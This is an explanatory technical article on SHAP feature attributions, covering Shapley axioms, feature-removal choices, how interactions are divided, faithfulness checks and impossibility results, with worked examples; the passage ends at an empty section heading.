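# Using SHAP values to check whether model explanations are faithful, and testing for the feature interactions they miss

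## SHAP values and the meaning of faithfulness

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to every feature of the input. For example, if a bank's model predicts a loan applicant's risk of default, SHAP assigns numbers to features such as the applicant's income, age and open accounts. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that applicant and a reference prediction, often the average over many applicants. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, basing it on a rule for dividing a team's earnings that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

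Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data, the kind banks, hospitals and fraud teams mostly keep. People read SHAP values as explanations, and researchers also use them to judge other explanations, such as a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Both uses depend on how well the values reflect what the model does, which is hard to establish. Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a large model's prediction, and a single number per feature can't show that two features mattered only in combination.

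### Dividing a prediction among features

An attribution is any score for how much a feature contributed to a prediction. There are dozens of methods for computing attributions, and they often give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The argument for preferring SHAP comes from game theory.

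Shapley considered how to divide what a group of players earns together. A coalition is any subset of the players, and a value function v gives the amount v(S) that the members of coalition S would earn without the other players. Suppose the players join the group one at a time, and each is credited with the change in v when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible joining orders.

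For a model, the players are the features. A coalition S is a set of features that stay at their actual values while something else stands in for the rest, and v(S) is the model's output in that condition. With d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over all S without i of  [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features.

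Take the model f = 2a + 3b + 4ab and the input a = b = 1, and let 0 stand in for a missing feature. The four coalitions have these values: v = 0 with neither feature, 2 with a alone, 3 with b alone, and 9 with both. If a arrives first it adds 2. If it arrives after b it adds 9 − 3 = 6, so its average is 4. For b the two figures are 3 and 9 − 2 = 7, which average to 5. The SHAP values are therefore 4 and 5, and they sum to the prediction of 9. (The 4 that a receives is not the coefficient on ab. It is 2 from a's own term plus half of the joint term.)

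Why this rule and not some other? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, answer with a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that take the form of a small additive model,

g(z) = φ(0) + φ(1)z(1) + … + φ(d)z(d)

where z(i) is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ(0) is the reference prediction. Six earlier methods turn out to have this form. Lundberg and Lee then state three properties:

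- Local accuracy: with all features present, g equals the model's prediction, so the attributions and the reference prediction add up to it.
- Missingness: a feature that was absent from the input in the first place gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that feature i adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution does not fall. Raise the joint coefficient in the example from 4 to 6, and a's value goes from 4 to 5.

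For a given value function, Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties. This result is based on older theorems in game theory. Shapley's own version used efficiency (another name for local accuracy), symmetry (players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share), dummy (a player who never adds anything gets nothing) and additivity (a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each).

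Additivity is the axiom that has drawn the most suspicion. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) observes that the sum of two games has no very natural meaning, and that without additivity, other rules also satisfy the remaining axioms. One of them splits the total equally among all features that are not dummies, which would give each feature in the example 4.5. Kumar and colleagues grant that this rule would be useless for a linear model, so something like additivity does seem necessary. But additivity fits additive models best, and people mostly use SHAP when their model is not additive.

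### SHAP as a regression

The same numbers come out of a regression, which is probably the more revealing way to think about them. Make a table with one row per coalition. The outcome is v(S), and the predictors are the zeros and ones that mark which features are present. Now fit the additive model g by weighted least squares, giving each coalition of size s the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

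where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fitted coefficients are exactly the SHAP values. (The least-squares form is older than SHAP: Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, credit it to Charnes and colleagues in 1988.) The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the fit has to pass through both. In between, very small and very large coalitions dominate. With ten features, a coalition of one weighs 70 times as much as a coalition of five.

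In the worked example, the constraint is φ(a) + φ(b) = 9, and the two remaining coalitions have equal weight. Minimising (2 − φ(a))² + (3 − φ(b))² under this constraint again gives φ(a) = 4 and φ(b) = 5. The fitted model therefore outputs 4 for a alone, when the true output is 2, and 5 for b alone, when the true output is 3. No additive model that outputs 0 for the empty coalition and 9 for the full one has a smaller squared error. SHAP values are the best additive summary of v in this sense, but they can still summarise a model poorly.

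Calculating SHAP values exactly requires v for all 2^d coalitions, about a million for 20 features, so most software uses a faster method. One approach samples random arrival orders and averages each feature's credit across them. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples coalitions and runs the weighted regression on those. TreeSHAP works only for models made of decision trees. It uses their branching structure to compute exact values without enumerating coalitions, in time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

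### Three ways to remove a feature

So far we have taken v as given. But most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose what replaces it, and the uniqueness theorem does not cover that choice.

The simplest choice is baseline removal, which takes the missing values from a single reference input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) recommends this version and gives a separate uniqueness result for it. The SHAP values depend heavily on the baseline. For the same model f = 2a + 3b + 4ab and input a = b = 1, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the SHAP values of a and b from 4 and 5 to 0 and 7. Feature a now has the same value in the baseline and the input, so b accounts for the whole difference between the prediction of 9 and the reference prediction of 2. Both sets of values are correct, because the first compares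 the input with one where both features are 0 and the second compares it with one that differs only in b.

Marginal removal uses background data, usually a sample of training cases, instead of a single baseline. It fills in the removed features with values from each background case in turn, regardless of the values of the remaining features, and averages the model's outputs. The resulting SHAP values equal the average of the baseline SHAP values computed with each background case as the baseline.

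Conditional removal averages the model's output only over cases that match the input on the features in S, so v(S) is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This accounts for how the missing features depend on the kept ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list four other variants, including one that draws each missing feature independently of the others and one that draws only from cases where the model gave a specified output.

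Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are statistically independent. Janzing and colleagues give an example with dependent features. In it, f = a and b is an exact copy of a, with both equal to 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. For the input a = b = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the gap to divide between the two features is 1/2.

Under marginal removal, keeping b and drawing a at random gives an expected output of 1/2, the same as keeping neither feature. Adding b changes nothing in either order, so its SHAP value is 0. Under conditional removal, b = 1 implies a = 1, so keeping b alone raises the expected output to 1. Feature b then adds 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Its SHAP value is the average, 1/4, which is half the total attribution even though the function does not use b.

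| Removal | What stands in for a missing feature | v with b alone | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | The value in one reference input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | Values from all background cases | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | Values from cases that match the kept features | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The name SHAP covers more than one of these rows. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but because those are hard to compute, they assumed independent features and approximated them with marginal expectations, so the theory and the software differed from the start. Usage still varies. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent releases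 of popular software default to the marginal one.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little strong, since the theorem holds for each value function separately. But having so many versions does mean that "the SHAP value of income was 0.3" is incomplete without an account of how the other features were removed.

### True to the model or true to the data

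Marginal and conditional removal each have committed defenders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the dispute its usual name in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They treat the algorithm's input values as causes of its output, so finding the effect of one input means setting its value while leaving the other inputs alone. The expected output under that intervention is the marginal expectation, whatever causal relations connect the features in the outside world. Conditioning on a = 1 also shifts the likely value of everything correlated with a, so it mixes the effects of those inputs with the effect of a.

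Conditional SHAP can mislead an auditor who wants to confirm that a model ignores a protected characteristic, because it can give that characteristic a large value merely for correlating with something the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They also found that the version computed directly from the training cases breaks down on continuous data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, the first feature added gets credit for the whole difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. Averaged over all orderings, every feature then gets the same share.

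The objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on inputs that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with features x1, x2 and a third feature that is always their product. Drawing the third at random while holding the first two fixed produces cases that violate this rule, and the training data contained no such cases. Altering the copy example shows how much this can matter. Let g = a + 10(a − b). Since b always equals a in real cases, g gives the same output as f = a on all of them. Conditional SHAP treats the two models alike and assigns 1/4 to each feature. For g, marginal SHAP assigns 5.5 to a and −5 to b. These large values are correct for someone who wants to know how g computes its output, since g returns 11 when a = 1 and b = 0, but for someone who cares about real cases, they describe behaviour that will never happen.

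Conditional removal requires the analyst to model how the features depend on one another, potentially for each of the 2^d coalitions, and errors in that second model carry over into the explanation. The values also depend on which redundant features the analyst chooses to list. Adding another copy of a to the example gives each of the three features a third of the gap instead of a half. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of removal a catch-22.

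Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they offer one experiment in favor of each. In the experiment favoring marginal values, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten features to the average, in order of SHAP value. Following marginal SHAP values reduced the predicted log odds of default far more than following conditional ones. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that comes from resetting that feature to its mean, so this result was close to guaranteed and the experiment mostly illustrates what marginal SHAP values measure.

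For the data side, they took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP. The goal here was to learn about the process that produced the data, and the fitted model was only a means of doing so. Marginal SHAP also recovered more of the true genes when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional SHAP estimates took six hours.

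Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, writes that the choice "is not a settled matter" and that the two versions estimate different quantities. Marginal or baseline removal seems the more natural starting point for checking whether an explanation matches a particular model, because neither credits a feature that the model ignores. However, part of the evidence then comes from impossible inputs.

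### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two should be kept separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

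Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not already know how the model works. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when words are highlighted, and their accuracy would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

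Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed eight versions of Shapley explanations to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. Scores on standard faithfulness metrics poorly predicted how clear participants found an explanation, which is some evidence that faithfulness and clarity differ in practice. The explanations made participants more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate.

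Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input where the omission shows. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. This is still difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the model's decision process is not directly observable, so every test relies on a proxy, and different proxies can lead to different verdicts. SHAP values are somewhat easier to validate than most explanations. Once the analyst has fixed a removal rule, they can compute or estimate v(S) by running the model and compare the SHAP values with it.

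Checking SHAP against the model is a different task from checking another explanation against SHAP, where the SHAP values serve as the reference. Suppose a language model labels a film review negative and says the word "dull" decided it. A researcher might check whether "dull" has the largest SHAP value of any word in the review. If it does not, the language model's explanation may be wrong, but the SHAP values may also be at fault. In the worked example, someone who explained the 9 by saying that a and b reinforce each other would be right, but the SHAP values 4 and 5 would not confirm it. Likewise, for f = a, the statement "b played no part" agrees with marginal SHAP and contradicts conditional SHAP. A mismatch with SHAP is therefore hard to interpret before SHAP has been checked against the model.

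Local accuracy, the property that SHAP values add up to the model's actual prediction, checks the arithmetic of an explanation rather than its faithfulness, because it holds for every model. In any arrival order, the credits run step by step from v of the empty coalition to v of the full one, so their total is always the difference between the two. The total can be correct even when the individual values are poorly estimated. For example, a single arrival order, a and then b, gives credits of 2 and 7, which add up to 9, although the SHAP values are 4 and 5. KernelSHAP imposes the correct total as a constraint, so its output passes however few coalitions it has sampled. When the total is wrong, the likely cause is a bug or a mix-up, such as comparing values for log odds with a predicted probability.

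Local accuracy cannot be a check on faithfulness, because models that behave differently can share the same SHAP values. For example, f = 2a + 3b + 4ab and h = 4a + 5b both predict 9 at a = b = 1. With a baseline of a = b = 0, both have SHAP values of 4 for a and 5 for b, so local accuracy holds for both. But if b changes to 0, f predicts 2 and h predicts 4.

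## How SHAP divides an interaction among features

The models f = 2a + 3b + 4ab and h = 4a + 5b have the same SHAP values at a = b = 1 because SHAP gives each feature half of the joint term 4ab. In any model, SHAP divides every interaction equally among the features involved. Splitting the value function into parts for single features, pairs, triples and so on shows why.

### Main effects and interactions

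For any coalition S, let

m(S) = sum over all L inside S of  (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

where L runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. For one feature this is m(a) = v(a) − v(∅), the main effect of a. For two features it is

m(ab) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

which is the second-order difference, the effect of adding both features minus the sum of the effects of adding each alone. For three features, m(abc) is what remains of v(abc) − v(∅) after subtracting the three main effects and the three pair terms. In 2a + 3b + 4ab, with a baseline of 0 and the input a = b = 1, the terms are simply the coefficients: m(a) = 2, m(b) = 3 and m(ab) = 4.

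Each value v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S, and no other set of numbers satisfies this for every coalition. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call the operation that computes m from v the Möbius transform. Statisticians use a similar decomposition, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which writes a model as a constant plus functions of one feature, functions of two features, and so on. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that m(S) for a single prediction equals the functional ANOVA component for S at that input. Baseline, marginal and conditional removal each produce their own decomposition.

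Interactions therefore depend on the removal rule, just as SHAP values do. In the example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lowers m(ab) from 4 to 0. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, under mild regularity conditions, each value function implies one way of writing the model as a sum of such components. They also prove the converse, that each way of writing the model as such a sum implies a value function.

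### Equal shares

In terms of the m(S), the SHAP value has a much shorter formula than the one with factorials:

φ(i) = sum over all S containing i of  m(S) / |S|

SHAP gives each feature its own main effect, half of every pair term it belongs to, a third of every triple term, and so on. These shares come from a method in game theory that averages each feature's credit over all the orders in which features can be added. In any one order, the term m(S) enters the total when the last member of S is added, and that feature gets all the credit for it. Each member of S is equally likely to be last in a random order, so each gets an equal share of m(S) on average.

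SHAP's equal shares ignore how an interaction builds up between the baseline and the input, an objection raised in *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026). For the model xy², with x and y rising together from 0 to 1, SHAP gives each feature 1/2. Crediting each feature for its part in every small step instead gives x 1/3 and y 2/3. On a German credit dataset, the paper's step-by-step method changed the priority ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. The method needs meaningful values between the two endpoints, which a yes-or-no feature lacks. It also still returns one number per feature, so it changes how an interaction is divided without showing that there was one.

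### A gate with a SHAP value of zero

With ten features there are 1,023 terms m(S), not counting the empty set, and SHAP reduces them to ten numbers. Many different models must therefore have the same SHAP values, as f and h do. Setting a to 0 lowers h by 4, which is the SHAP value of a in both models, but it lowers f by 6.

The loss can be more serious than a wrong magnitude. Consider the gate model

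f = ab − ac

at a = b = c = 1, with a baseline of 0 for all three features. One could imagine a credit score in which a records whether the lender has a credit report, b records a history of repayments in that report, and c records a default. When a = 1 the score is b − c. When a = 0 it is 0, whatever b and c are.

| Coalition S | v(S) | Sum of the SHAP values in S |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
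| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | −1/2 |
| a, b | 1 | 1/2 |
| a, c | −1 | −1/2 |
| b, c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 |

The only nonzero terms are m(ab) = 1 and m(ac) = −1. Feature a gets half of each, so its SHAP value is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Feature b gets 1/2 and c gets −1/2. The additive model (b − c)/2, which does not use a, has the same SHAP values. A reader would conclude from them that b and c have opposite effects and that a is irrelevant, although a determines whether b and c affect the output.

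The last column shows what the SHAP values imply for each coalition. It is wrong by 1/2 for four of the eight. It is right for the full coalition, as local accuracy guarantees, and for removing a alone, which leaves the prediction at 0. An analyst who checked a's SHAP value of zero by deleting a and rerunning the model would find nothing wrong, because the gate only shows up when a changes together with b or c.

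It also shows up across inputs. For an applicant with a = b = 1 and c = 0, the SHAP value of a is 1/2, and for one with a = c = 1 and b = 0 it is −1/2. The same value of a thus gets three different SHAP values depending on the rest of the input. By contrast, *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) shows that if a feature enters the model additively, two cases with equal values of that feature get equal SHAP values for it. Plots of SHAP values against feature values often have a vertical scatter, which Bordt and von Luxburg trace to interactions folded into the single-feature scores. A person who receives an explanation of only one decision cannot see this scatter.

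### Synergy and redundancy

An interaction can mean that the output requires both features or that either one is enough, and SHAP can give the same values in both cases. Suppose one model outputs 1 if a AND b are both 1, and another outputs 1 if a OR b is 1. With a baseline of 0 and the input a = b = 1, the AND model has main effects of 0 and an interaction of m(ab) = 1. The OR model has main effects of 1 and m(ab) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. SHAP splits the interaction equally, so each feature gets 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 in the AND model and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the OR model. But removing one feature changes the AND model's output to 0 and leaves the OR model's output at 1.

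A positive second-order difference is usually called synergy and a negative one redundancy. The sign is a useful but imperfect guide. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that OR with both inputs active and AND with one input inactive can have the same interaction value. If the background data contain all four combinations of a and b equally often, marginal removal gives m(ab) = −1/4 in both cases. In the OR model the features substitute for each other, while in the AND model the inactive feature stops the other from affecting the output.

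Pair scores can also miss an interaction entirely. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent and evenly split between 0 and 1, knowing any two of them leaves the expected output at 1/2, so every main effect and pair term is zero and only the three-way term m(abc) remains. Some pair scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way term over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4. Neither result shows that all three features are needed.

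Correlated inputs bring in another kind of redundancy, one that exists in the data and need not exist in the model. Recall the model f = a, where b is an exact copy of a and both are 1 in half of all cases. Under conditional removal, knowing either feature reveals the other, so at a = b = 1

m(ab) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2

Conditional removal gives a sizeable negative interaction here, even though the model uses only one feature. Under marginal removal, v(b) is 1/2 instead of 1, and the interaction m(ab) is 0. Conditional removal therefore cannot show whether the model treats a and b as substitutes or the two features carry the same information. Fumagalli and colleagues find the same effect for linear models with correlated inputs.

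The two kinds of cooperation, from interactions and from dependencies between features, can cancel out. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study how much of an outcome's variance each set of features can predict across a whole dataset, rather than for one prediction. In their example, the outcome is x1 + x2 + c·x1·x2, with normally distributed features of variance 1. If c = 0 and the features are uncorrelated, each predicts half of the variance and together they predict all of it. If c is the square root of 6 and the correlation is 0.5, the proportions are the same, because the synergy from the product adds as much as the overlap between the features takes away. Even the values of all coalitions can't separate the two effects in this case, so König and colleagues fit an additive approximation to the predictor itself.

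Marginal removal keeps correlation out of the interaction terms, but it creates impossible inputs, which can add interactions that are absent in real cases. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) considers a model with the term x1·x2, where x2 is 1 whenever x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. In real cases this product depends only on x1, since it equals x1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, but marginal removal still produces an interaction.

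Both kinds of cooperation occur in ordinary datasets. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) modelled hourly demand for shared bicycles, where the effect of the hour differs between workdays and weekends. An additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, and a model that allowed a few low-order interactions had 6.2%. Their example of redundancy is predicting which tree species covers a plot of land. Altitude and soil type are both informative but strongly related, since alpine soils occur only at high altitudes. The additive model reached 72.4% accuracy on this task, and the model with interactions reached 82.2%. SHAP values alone would not have shown which kind of cooperation each dataset had.

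### The same model on another scale

Whether features interact can depend on the units of the output. Many classifiers add evidence in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the total to a probability p at the last step. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with neither feature present, and each feature adds 2.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.018 |
| a | −2 | 0.119 |
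| b | −2 | 0.119 |
| a, b | 0 | 0.500 |
| Second-order difference | 0 | 0.28 |

The two features do not interact in log-odds. In probability, each feature alone adds 0.10 and the two together add 0.48, so more than half of the joint effect is interaction. If the starting log-odds are 0 instead of −4, the same two effects of +2 raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 with one feature and to 0.98 with both, and the second-order difference is −0.28. The features now look redundant, although the model still adds their effects in the same way.

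Medical statisticians have long faced this problem. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* lists three definitions of an interaction between two treatments, based on differences in risk, ratios of risk and ratios of odds. If the probabilities in the table were response rates in a trial, the interaction would be positive using risk differences, negative using risk ratios (a ratio of 0.63, where 1 means no interaction) and absent using odds ratios.

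The choice between probabilities and log-odds matters when a model is very confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. In one example, two cues both support an answer, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation in probabilities makes the cue look unimportant. KernelSHAP recovered planted OR rules more reliably with log-odds when probabilities were close to 0 or 1. However, it did worse on AND rules with log-odds, and the switch brought no consistent benefit on natural text.

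*Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues that in many applications the apparent non-additivity comes from a nonlinear distortion of the value function. Rescaling the output removes some interactions. For example, the coalition values of 2a + 3b + 4ab are 0, 2, 3 and 9, and an increasing transformation that maps them to 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes them additive. But rescaling cannot remove the interaction in the gate model, because adding a to b raises the output, adding a to c lowers it, and no increasing transformation can change the direction of an effect. A genetics paper, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, makes the same point about genes whose effect reverses between environments.

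The best default for an explanation seems to be the scale on which people use the model's output. A lender that sets interest rates by expected loss cares about probabilities, so for that lender the 0.28 is a real effect. Someone studying how the model combines evidence would do better with log-odds.

Either way, the order of operations also needs stating, because averaging probabilities over background cases and then converting to log-odds is different from averaging log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. The two procedures define different value functions and so generally give different SHAP values.

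### When the scores recover the model

If a model has no interactions between features, SHAP has nothing to divide, so its values should describe the model completely. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this, and their theorem also covers explanations with scores for groups of features.

A generalized additive model of order n is a sum of functions that each depend on at most n features. Order 1 is the ordinary additive model, whose single-feature functions can have any shape, and order 2 also allows functions of two features. An interaction index of order n gives a score to every group of up to n features, and SHAP is the case n = 1. By the theorem, if the model has order n, an index of order n returns its components exactly, with the score for each group S equal to m(S). This holds for the n-Shapley, Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap families of indices, because they differ only in how they distribute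 interactions among more than n features, and a model of order n has no such interactions.

The proof mostly consists of showing that m(S) is zero for every group S with more than n features. The model is a sum of functions that each use at most n features, so for any one of these functions, S contains some feature i that the function does not use. In the formula for m(S), each coalition that lacks i can be paired with the same coalition plus i. The two terms have opposite signs, and adding i does not change the function's expected value, so they cancel. This is true of every function in the sum, so m(S) is zero.

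The step about adding i depends on the removal rule. It always holds under marginal removal, however strongly the features depend on one another, and therefore also under baseline removal, which is marginal removal with a single background case. Under conditional removal it requires independent features, because otherwise learning the value of i changes the distribution of the features that the function uses. Bordt and von Luxburg give a counterexample with f = x1 + x2, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional SHAP value of x1 is (1 + ρ/2)·x1 − (ρ/2)·x2. With ρ = 0.5, x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, conditional SHAP gives 2.5 and −0.5, while marginal SHAP gives 2 and 0, the two terms of the sum.

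One experiment checked this result on an additive model trained on US census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. For the feature plotted, the values from the standard KernelSHAP software lay almost exactly on the curve that the model had learned. The curve had steps, so SHAP values can be faithful to sharply nonlinear models as long as the nonlinearity stays within single features. The gate model does have interactions between features, and an order-2 index would describe it completely by returning 1 for the pair ab, −1 for ac and 0 for everything else.

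Recovery has some limits apart from the removal rule. The model has to be additive on the scale being explained, so a classifier that adds up log-odds will not pass if its probabilities are explained. The index returns one valid way of writing the model, which may not be the way its designer wrote it. With a baseline of (1, 0), the index returns 2a + 3b + 4ab as 2 + 2(a − 1) + 7b + 4(a − 1)b. High-order terms are also hard to estimate from samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard patterns, using up to a million samples for each coalition. They could estimate an interaction among three features precisely, but could only detect one among seven. With too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order interactions that did not exist.

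The converse of the theorem is also false. A set of SHAP values cannot show that a model is additive, as the gate model and (b − c)/2 demonstrate, and Enouen and Liu prove a stronger negative result. They suggest training an additive model on the same data and trusting SHAP if the additive model matches the original's accuracy or predictions. Matching accuracy is not enough, however, because an additive model can match or beat the accuracy of a classifier that is far from additive. Across four datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training cases, tended to be less accurate than additive models and yet contained very high-order interactions.

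## What has been proved about SHAP values

Across many inputs, marginal SHAP values show the shape of each component of an additive model, but a single SHAP value can mislead. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = x, where the single feature x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, the prediction equals the average prediction, 0.5, so the SHAP value is 0. A reader could conclude that the feature doesn't matter here, even though any increase in x raises the prediction by the same amount. The model has only one feature, so interactions can't be the cause. The model 1 − x and the constant model 1/2 also predict 0.5 at this input with a SHAP value of 0, so the explanation is the same whether increasing x would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged.

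### Guessing which way a model moves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the model's output rises as a feature increases near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The user decides whether to reject the null using only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is a worst-case figure, the lowest probability over all models in the class for which the relevant hypothesis is true.

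According to the theorem, the specificity and sensitivity of any test based on a complete and linear attribution method add up to at most 1. Guessing can reach the same total without using the attributions. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. No such test therefore has a better guarantee than guessing.

"Complete" means locally accurate. "Linear" here means that in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP with baseline or marginal removal has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the input. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.

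The theorem assumes that some of the background data lies outside the interval the question is about. It also assumes that the class of models includes models that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

The proof works because a SHAP value depends on the average prediction, which depends on what the model does far from the input. For example, a user may want to know how f(x) = x behaves between 0.4 and 0.6. If the line bends at 0.6 and continues with slope β, the average prediction becomes 0.42 + 0.08β, so the SHAP value at 0.5 is 0.08 × (1 − β). This is 0 for β = 1, 1 for β = −11.5, and −1 for β = 13.5, although the model has a slope of 1 near the input in all three cases. Bending a falling line in the same way can also give it any SHAP value. Any value the user sees could therefore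 come from a model that rises near the input or from one that falls. For several features, the proof adds up one bent function per feature, so the counterexamples are additive models.

A narrower class of models can escape the theorem. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing the SHAP value by the distance between x and its mean gives the slope, except when x is exactly at the mean, as in the opening example. But simple models are not safe in general. Consider ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and background values of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers. For a = 1, the SHAP value is −0.64 and the slope is +1. Over random draws of a, the two signs disagree 31% of the time. Always answering "falls" would also be wrong 31% of the time, so the SHAP value adds almost nothing. This is a case of a more general result in which Bilodeau and colleagues put the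 error rate between 25% and 50%. (Their calculation needs the background mean of x to be zero, a condition missing from their statement of the result.)

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" also tests whether trained networks behave like the worst case. The experiments covered five tabular datasets, including wine origins and credit approvals, and three image datasets, with ten neural networks per dataset trained from different random seeds and 20 test cases explained per network. Each test moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether raising it gave higher outputs than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results about as well as chance in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that look only near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data.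 On images, every method was close to chance.

These experiments test whether a positive SHAP value means that raising the feature raises the output, and whether a value near zero means that the output is insensitive to the feature. People read SHAP values this way, including in clinical-trial research, but the definition doesn't support it. A SHAP value compares the feature's actual value with background values, which may be far from it. The poor results are therefore evidence against this reading, but they don't show whether the values were accurate as comparisons with the background.

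Running the model at points near the input shows how it behaves there. In the opening example, one extra run at x = 0.55 shows that the output rises. Harder questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether 5% changes to ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This estimate assumes a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

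### One value or the whole curve

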